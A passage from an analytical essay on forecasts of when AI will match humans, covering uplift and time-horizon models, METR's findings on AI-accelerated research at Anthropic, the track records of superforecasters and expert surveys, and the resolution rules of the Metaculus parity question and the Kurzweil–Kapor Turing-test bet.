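Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. On these estimates, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date in spring 2028.

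This method makes the forecast less sensitive to the threshold. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 40 delays the automated coder by only five months. The weak point is now the estimate of present uplift. A METR study measured uplifts between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Kokotajlo's higher figure draws partly on a survey of Anthropic employees, who put their own uplift at 4 on average and may well have overestimated it.

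The modellers were encouraged that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, but the agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before settling on his own uplift figures.

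### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR changed the forecasts again with a report on its 11-week study of how Anthropic's staff use AI in their own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

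Even under Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive one, there was less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presented new forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher, roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. They calculated the date in several ways.

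| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
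| Run the AI Futures model and keep only the runs that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The February date in the last row becomes later if the surviving runs must also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May. Either way, that row is the least trustworthy, because a model that assigned such a low probability to the present state of affairs may be wrong in other ways too. Lifland and colleagues did not reach a firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

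The other dates are close together, but several depend on information from one company, and METR's 80% is a guess. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Both could be right if the extra money paid for staff and experiments. In that case, AI's own contribution would be smaller than METR thinks, and the dates should be later.

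Naam's main objection is that models do much worse at real work than on benchmarks. From company data, he estimates that AI's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes successfully 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes for research tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark trends imply horizons 41 and 33 times as long. A gap of that size is about five doublings, so at the recent pace performance on real work would lag benchmarks by less than two years. But Naam argues that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has been growing far more slowly than the benchmark horizon. If so, the gap will widen.

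OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At that modest level of success, the length of tasks agents could complete at least doubled in seven months, which is about the pace of METR's original trend.

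The 80% horizon can lag behind because success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents had a 79% success rate when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at every part of the job, including deciding what to study, and the evidence on that skill is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, on tasks with a checkable answer. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

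The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. This seems reasonable given how uneven the evidence is.

### How these milestones differ from parity

None of these calculations gives a date for parity. Moravec's covers only hardware. Cotra's transformative AI could change the world by working alongside people without being able to replace them, and Cotra noted that HLMI is a stronger condition for this reason. An automated coder needs to be good at only one occupation, and a superhuman AI researcher at only one field. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two most capable on Epoch AI's general index, on tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

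Another AI Futures Project milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, comes closer. It is defined as a system at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. For mental work this is a higher standard than parity, since most people are not top experts at anything. In November the forecasters gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They expect it so soon after the superhuman AI researcher because automated researchers would quickly build better systems. This step is harder to calculate than the earlier ones because nobody has yet observed research done without humans. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which set out the group's original reasoning about this stage, says there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively and that intuitive judgement is necessary.

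Since August the group's forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a missed date would not count against a forecast if governments or companies had slowed development down. Survey respondents who give a date for HLMI, however, are supposed to allow for at least some possible causes of delay. Even top-expert-dominating AI could fall short of HLMI, which includes physical work, such as installing servers, and requires machines to be cheaper than the people they replace.

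## How forecasts of nearer AI milestones turned out

Nobody can score a parity forecast yet, but superforecasters, AI researchers and company leaders have forecast test scores, contest results and revenues, and the dates for many of those forecasts have passed. Since 2021, most of these forecasters have expected AI to improve at mathematics and programming more slowly than it did. They have underestimated progress in robotics and video games less consistently. Some of the best benchmark forecasts came from people with no forecasting credentials.

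### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast AI progress, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Hadshar, participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons with teams. The institute gave prizes for good reasoning as well as accuracy, because it wanted to know whether people who disagreed could persuade one another.

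The tournament used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for dates after 2030, because some outcomes would not be known until 2100. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best. Superforecasters did better at this than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may not reflect better judgement about the future.

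The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, four of which concerned AI capabilities. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (mathematics contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

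| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. On the olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But all four misses came from language models improving faster than expected, so a forecaster who got one wrong would probably get the others wrong too. The expert figures also come from few people, since only about thirty AI experts answered the tournament's main questions on AI risk.

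Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments suggests what may have gone wrong. Those who expected slow progress said that scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with more computation and data, might stop holding. They also pointed to the poor record of past forecasts of advanced AI. Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts are a good reason to be unsure of the date, but a weaker reason to expect a late one.

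The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on green technology, where it was slow. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

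Individual members of both groups also failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods were hard to beat because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

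Earlier forecasts on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks had also underestimated progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through the crowd-forecasting platform Hypermind. His *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that after a year the results were in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that by the second year machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

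An accurate final forecast on such a benchmark can be very weak evidence of forecasting skill. Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) ended with a median forecast of 95.05%, and the best score was 94.8%. But forecasters could update until the day the question resolved, by which time most of the answer was public. The tournament is a better test because participants had to stop forecasting in October 2022.

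It also included a question close to parity, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The question is still open.

### Tasks in the AI Impacts surveys

AI researchers have a longer record, because in the surveys on HLMI they also forecast narrower tasks. The 2016 survey had 32, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Levermore (2023) scored them in February 2023 and judged that researchers had expected about nine to be feasible by then, and that ten were. Researchers had given eight tasks at least even odds of being feasible in the period Levermore checked. Four of those eight were feasible, as were six others that researchers had expected to take ten years.

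The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore also calculated the score they would have had if researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long. Both changes made the score worse, so researchers in 2016 had the overall pace about right.

The researchers were much less accurate about which tasks AI would do first. Giving each of the 32 tasks a 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. Levermore's method was slightly unfair to them because it rounded many of their probabilities down. Text and programming progressed faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

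The 2022 survey repeated the questions, but researchers' forecasts were far less accurate. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the forecasts from both surveys with what AI had done by 2023. The table lists some of the tasks, with updated results for mathematics.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
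| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |
| Beat the best people at *StarCraft* | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best people at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

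By Alexander's count, six tasks came earlier than the 2016 survey's median forecasts and six came later. For the 2022 survey, nine came earlier and none later. The 2022 count is one-sided because that survey's earliest median was 2024, so no task could yet be late when Alexander wrote.

The better evidence is that researchers had given eight of those nine successes less than a 10% chance each of coming so soon. AI had already done several of the tasks before the survey. ChatGPT did another five within three months of it, and researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Again, this is less evidence than it seems, because a single product accounts for all five. Some respondents may also have had a stricter standard than the judges, since "explain its moves" and "answer questions well" leave a lot of room for opinion.

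Alexander suggests that researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable, perhaps five to ten for something moderately hard, and that they chose similar numbers in 2016 and 2022. If so, the 2016 forecasts did well partly by luck. The dates partly support this. Between the two surveys, the typical median date moved three years later, half the six years it would have moved if researchers had given the same number of years both times.

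The largest errors since then have been in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, as Todd reports, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem was about 2054. The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that have each carried a $1 million prize since 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, according to Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*. The announcement came less than two years after the survey and about 28 years before the forecast date. Researchers in the same survey gave even odds of HLMI by 2042, according to Portfolio, so they expected a machine better than people at every task twelve years before AI solved such a problem. In 2023 the gap had been three years.

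### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

One-off surveys make it hard to track how individuals change their minds. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and it plans to question the same people repeatedly for three years. The experts are AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

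*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This has happened, so the forecast gets a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the score doesn't reflect that it happened fourteen years before the deadline. If the 60% were spread evenly over the period, it would be about 4% a year, which would have given only a small chance of success by September 2026. Todd, who is also on the panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027 and now calls that forecast "woefully off".

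Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from differences between people. A median therefore leaves out much of what the panel thinks.

For its eighth wave, the panel answered questions between 20 April and 11 May 2026. On the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and both groups gave that an 80% chance. (A footnote to the institute's post describes a harder test, in which AI has to beat the top human performance and not just the 90th-percentile professional.)

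In this wave the superforecasters were no longer the slower group. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their ratings of AI's importance by 2040 more than the experts had. The panel uses a ten-point scale, on which 7 means as important to its decade as credit cards and 8 means as important to its century as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters had underestimated AI more, so it would be reasonable for them to move further, although the survey cannot show that this was the reason.

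Even the new forecasts may underestimate progress. The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

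For a horizon of eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings. At METR's slowest estimated pace, one doubling every 196 days, that would take nine months, until early 2027. The panel must have expected the trend to slow down sharply or given it little weight. Their forecasts could still turn out to be right because the milestone may be hard to measure. An 80% horizon of eight hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 32 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it may need harder tasks before anyone can tell whether a model has reached the eight-hour mark.

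LEAP's questions have caused trouble too. One described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. A panelist who was certain of slow progress, but expected a third of the others to disagree, should answer 67%. The Forecasting Research Institute's report confused these percentages with the probability of each scenario, and the institute corrected it after readers noticed, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s…* (2025) also objected that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI. That is a serious complaint, since a panelist who expected less progress than that had no option that matched that view.

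### Who underestimated recent progress?

Todd's October 2026 article is the broadest attempt so far to compare forecasters over the same period, the previous 18 months. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Some of the forecasts were Todd's own, made in a March 2025 article and on the LEAP panel from August.

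The largest misses were on mathematics and programming tests. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel had forecast lower scores than he did on both tests.

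Revenue grew faster than expected as well. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, written to describe unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

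Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the earlier trend. He also expected test scores to rise by equal amounts rather than by equal multiples. If a model's score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next comparable step is to 8%, not 6%.

The basic result is probably right, because many of the forecasts have fixed wording and public outcomes. But Todd chose the items after seeing the outcomes, and several of them measure much the same thing. If models get better at reasoning, they will do better at both hard mathematics and programming contests, and the companies that sell them will probably earn more. Eighteen months of unusually fast progress is close to a single observation, and the same groups might have ranked in the opposite order if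 progress had slowed.

His "almost everyone" also has exceptions. Epoch AI reports on a survey by the website AI Digest in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the site's newsletter or social media, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At time of survey | Median forecast | Result |
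|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, annual rate | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

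The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than the one Todd made several months later for the end of 2026. Some had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24%, around the time of the survey. Their forecasts for SWE-bench were too high, but their only bad miss on a benchmark was Cybench, where many thought companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. Their revenue forecast was too low by nearly a factor of two, partly because the survey had given them a figure that was already four months out of date. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

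Todd's verdict that company leaders' forecasts were slightly too fast is his least secure. By his own rule, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18, and up to three times as long as predicted is more than slightly off. AI Forecast Ledger marks three of their predictions for 2025 as missed: Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human. The first two might still come true within the delay Todd allows, but Musk's is unlikely to. The ledger records the loudest predictions by design, so it probably makes the leaders look worse than they are, and a handful of cases is too few to settle whether Todd is right.

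### From milestones to parity

If forecasters have underestimated AI on tests, parity may also come sooner than they say. The simplest argument for this is that the same people, with the same habits, made both kinds of forecast. Someone who keeps expecting a trend to slow down will predict dates that are too late for both FrontierMath and parity. If forecasters regularly expect things to take twice as long as they do, a full correction would move the LEAP experts' median from 2050 to about 2038.

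But a correction learned in one period can fail in the next. In early 2023, the 2016 survey gave no reason to move its dates earlier or later. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes, as Steinhardt's machine-learning researchers did, and adjusting their new forecasts then corrects the same error twice. Grace and colleagues found that in the year the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, researchers moved only 21 of the 32 task dates earlier and the other 11 later. They had hardly revised their narrow forecasts but had certainly changed their minds about general ability. The panel's forecasts of the METR horizon suggest that some of the old caution remained in spring 2026.

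A second difficulty is that parity depends on the slowest task. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do research mathematics by 2054, learn a job as it goes along by 2048 and handle household objects by 2045. The forecast for parity is then 2054. If AI can do research mathematics in 2026, 28 years early, the parity forecast moves only six years, to 2048. If the forecaster had expected household robotics in 2060, the surprise in mathematics would not change the parity forecast at all, unless it was also a reason to expect better robots sooner.

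Whether it is such a reason depends on how closely different abilities improve together. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld rise along with scores on programming tests, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. A single model now does all these things, whereas the chess and theorem-proving programs that misled the founders each did only one. But the results of the 2016 survey are a reason not to rely on this too much, since text and code milestones came early and robotics milestones came late during the same six years.

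People who build tests also choose tasks that models cannot do yet but might do soon, since a test that every model fails for ten years is of little use. The tasks need answers that a computer can mark, and companies then train their models to do well on them. Scores would therefore rise quickly even if progress in ordinary work were slower, and the forecasters' errors on tests would be larger than their errors about jobs. This objection applies less to the 2016 list, which included laundry and races as well as things that computers were already good at. On that list, the errors roughly cancelled out.

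Some forecasters disagree mainly about this. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who expects parity to take several decades. Unexpectedly high scores on FrontierMath don't contradict Erdil's view. The revenue figures are harder to reconcile with it, since customers presumably pay for models that are useful to them, but revenue can also grow very fast while AI does only a small part of most jobs. Todd estimates that 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025. Most forecasters had expected 4%, so they were too low on this as well, but 5.7% is still far from parity.

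Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense for most knowledge work, because it can answer questions in quantum physics that most office workers could not. But it gets confused, makes things up, lacks initiative and often misjudges its situation, which holds it back. He expects these faults to shrink about as fast as the time horizon grows, though he lists reasons why they might not. AI may need a kind of continuous memory that written notes can't replace. It may also be harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there are fewer examples to learn from, and test scores provide little evidence about either possibility.

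The tournament offers a little direct evidence on whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run forecasts. The institute found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Those estimates didn't cover the date of parity, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the institute could easily have missed a real connection. More of the tournament's questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolve in 2030.

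On balance, the record is a reason to move forecast dates earlier when parity is defined to cover only mental work, as it is in LEAP. The shift should probably be smaller than the full correction to 2038. The record is a much weaker reason to move the date for HLMI, because HLMI also requires machines to do physical work, and forecasters were too optimistic about robots on the one list of tasks that included much of it.

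## The Metaculus question on parity before 2040

Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of parity before 2040 at 96%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that in July 2023 this was the site's most popular AI question with a date after 2030. The forecast is about a single two-hour exam and counts only if somebody holds that exam, so the 96% should not be read as near certainty that machines will soon equal people.

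### The exam

*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), presumably written by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus, proposes a test in which three expert interviewers question one machine and three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. The students come from universities in the top 25 on a recognised list, and the interviewers do not select them. For two hours the interviewers put the same questions to all four, by text, image, speech or other electronic means. The interviewers choose the questions and are supposed to favour the humans. Everyone may use the internet, but nobody may consult another person. A disinterested third party then marks the answers without knowing who gave them. The answer is yes if the machine outscores at least two of the three students before 2040.

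The machine doesn't have to seem human, as it would in a Turing test. If it proved a theorem in four seconds, it would reveal that it was a machine, but it would still get the marks. The interviewers also have to ask every candidate the same questions, so they can't pursue one candidate's odd answer as a good interrogator would in Turing's game. The two tests are easy to confuse, and Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) did so when it described a machine that passes if the interviewers cannot work out which candidate it is.

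Comparing the machine with specialists makes the exam easier than it looks. Suppose a third of the questions come from each subject, and each student scores 80% in their own subject and 40% in the other two. Every student averages 53%, so a machine that scores 60% in all three subjects beats all of them, although each student is better than the machine at what they study. The interviewers could prevent this by asking about other things, since the terms do not specify which subjects the exam should cover or what the interviewers are expert in. But if they asked only about the few things that machines do strangely badly, they could fail a machine that was far better than the students at everything else.

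Luck also affects the result. If the machine and the students are equally able, the machine has a 50% chance of finishing in the top two. The terms don't make clear whether a failed exam settles the question or later attempts count. If they do count, a machine with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five exams.

Chatbots have created another problem since 2016. The students may use the internet, and the terms only bar them from finding the candidate machine there. They could paste every question into a rival company's chatbot and hand in its answers. The machine would then have to beat three people using its closest competitors, and a tie would not be enough. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a version of the question on a play-money prediction market, fixes this by banning other AI systems. It also requires the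 organiser to try to remove AI-written panels from search results.

### The community forecast

Metaculus calculates its community figure by taking a median of each person's latest forecast, excluding bots and giving newer forecasts more weight. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the weight of the nth is proportional to e^√n. With 2,800 forecasts, about the newest 70 get half the total weight. By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime, about 22 months here, unless the forecaster renews it. These rules keep the figure up to date, but they also make it mostly reflect a small number of recent forecasters.

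On 20 October 2024, Anthony's question had a median of 97.5% and a mean of 83.2%, from 1,386 forecasters. The median had fallen to 96% by September 2025 and was still there on 21 November, when the page listed about 2,800 forecasters. AI improved a great deal during that time, yet the implied chance of no parity before 2040 rose from 2.5% to 4%. A change this small may only reflect which forecasters had visited the page recently.

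The gap between the median and the mean shows that many forecasters gave parity a much lower chance than the median. Metaculus accepts no forecast above 99.9%, so the more confident half could be at most 2.4 points above the median. If both figures use the same weights, the less confident half must have averaged between 66% and 69%. Mild doubt could have been widespread, or about 15% of forecasters could have given parity a chance near 5% while nearly everyone else agreed with the median. The choice of average matters a good deal, since the median implies a one in 40 chance that the machine fails and the mean implies one in six.

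A forecast this close to 100% is also a poor measure of progress, though people have tried to use it as one. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* copies a Metaculus question on whether the odds of parity will triple within two months, which would be a sign of a sudden advance. Tripling the odds would move a forecast of 60% to 82%, an obvious change, but it would move a forecast of 96%, or odds of 24 to 1, only to 98.6%, which a few dozen optimists could cause in a month with little AI news. The question also requires the odds to triple in another, more elaborate aggregate, which Metaculus retired in November 2024.

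Forecasts of a date can change more. In February 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave 2036 as the expected date for a system that could pass a Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. By 26 October 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for what appears to be the same question, now about "weakly general" AI.

The median forecast for a fully general AI system was November 2030, with a 25% chance of a date after October 2036. These forecasters must have given a date after 2039 well over a 4% chance, perhaps about 20%. They were considering a different test, and the parity exam may be easier, but the rules for settling the parity question also push its figure up.

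### If nobody holds the exam

If nobody holds the exam before 2040, the question resolves as ambiguous and Metaculus scores no one. The only forecasts that ever count are those in a world where the exam took place, so the best forecast to give is

P(machine passes | exam held) = P(exam held and machine passes) / P(exam held)

This can be much higher than the chance that machines will be able to pass. Somebody has to recruit the interviewers, students and marker, and the most likely organiser is a company or enthusiast who expects the machine to win. If machines are still far from passing in 2039, few people will bother to run the test.

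A hypothetical forecaster, Jonas, thinks there is a 50% chance that machines will be able to pass the exam by 2040. If they can, he puts the chance that someone will hold the exam at 50% and assumes that the machine will then pass. If they cannot, he puts the chance of an exam at 2%.

| | Exam held | No exam |
|---|---|---|
| Machines able to pass (50%) | 25%, yes | 25%, ambiguous |
| Machines not able to pass (50%) | 1%, no | 49%, ambiguous |

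Jonas thinks machines have a 50% chance of reaching this standard, but he gives the question only a 25% chance of resolving yes and a 1% chance of resolving no. Forecasts are scored only in those two cases, which together have a 26% chance, so his best forecast is 25/26, or 96%.

The scoring gives him a reason to answer this way. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score on which higher is better. A forecast of 50% always gets zero. A forecast of 96% gains 94 points if the machine passes and loses 364 if it fails. Given Jonas's beliefs, a forecast of 96% has an expected score of about 20 points, so he would give up those points by reporting his real opinion of machines.

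Nobody knows how many forecasters reason like Jonas. The instruction to "assume" that someone will hold the exam encourages a different reading. A forecaster who takes it literally would imagine an exam on a fixed date, regardless of who wanted it, and Jonas would answer 50% to that. Most people probably just say how good they expect AI to be. The community figure mixes all these answers, so we can't tell from it how likely forecasters think parity is.

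Metaculus now warns question writers about this problem, citing a question on whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv during 2022. After unclear reports in February, that question could end only as yes or ambiguous, which rewarded people for forecasting yes with great confidence, so Metaculus closed it as ambiguous. Metaculus requires every yes-or-no question to have a clear route to both answers. The parity question can end as no if a machine fails the exam, so it does not plainly break the rule, although few people have any reason to arrange such an exam.

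Forecasts on the same wording were much lower in July 2023, when eight superforecasters in the study by McCaslin and colleagues put the chance at 53% and four experts worried about AI put it at 60%. Some of the difference from 96% must be due to the two years of progress that followed. But McCaslin and colleagues also asked for the probability that the question would resolve as true, and paid people the same amount whatever they answered. Anyone who took the instruction literally would have given a lower number to allow for the chance that the exam would never happen, whereas on Metaculus that chance makes no difference.

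### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the 2030 version

A bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor avoids the problem because it has a scheduled test and will have a winner whatever happens. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

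*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in between, appoints three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates for two hours by text message, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a trial. All the candidates may invent a life story. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

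- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the foils.

Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029, and otherwise Kapor wins. Either side can pay for an early session, and the final one is in 2029. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't set how many the computer has to pass, so the committee may have to decide.

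This is much harder than the short games in which GPT-4.5 passed as human 73% of the time, because a judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, or teach the candidate something and later check whether it has learned it. Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as a pass. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found the chatbot in that year's London contest lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

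The Metaculus user Matthew_Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to the site's forecasters, who gave Kurzweil an 85% chance on 30 October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at only 60% that July, with 63 traders. In 2023 McCaslin and colleagues' superforecasters had said 43% and their experts 57%. (Both groups also thought that the result would tell them little about the risk of extinction.)

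Metaculus forecasters also seem to disagree among themselves. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029 at the end of October 2025, and a 25% chance of a date after October 2033. That implies a little over a 50% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, compared with 85% for the bet. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but they sound similar enough that a 30-point gap is surprising. The number of forecasters also differed, with 175 on the date question and 525 on the bet. It would be unwise to rely on any of these figures to the nearest ten points.

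The Manifold version of the parity question handles a missing exam differently. It resolves yes if a machine passes before 2030, and no if someone examines a state-of-the-art system in 2029 and it fails. Otherwise it resolves to the question author's probability that an existing system could pass. This removes Jonas's reason to say 96%, but traders have to predict one person's opinion. The price was 74% in May 2026. Manifold had shown the same price and the same 32 traders in April 2025, before a year of rapid progress, so the price is very weak evidence of current opinion.

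| Forecast | Deadline | If nobody holds the test | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Metaculus | Before 2040 | Nobody is scored | 96% (November 2025) |
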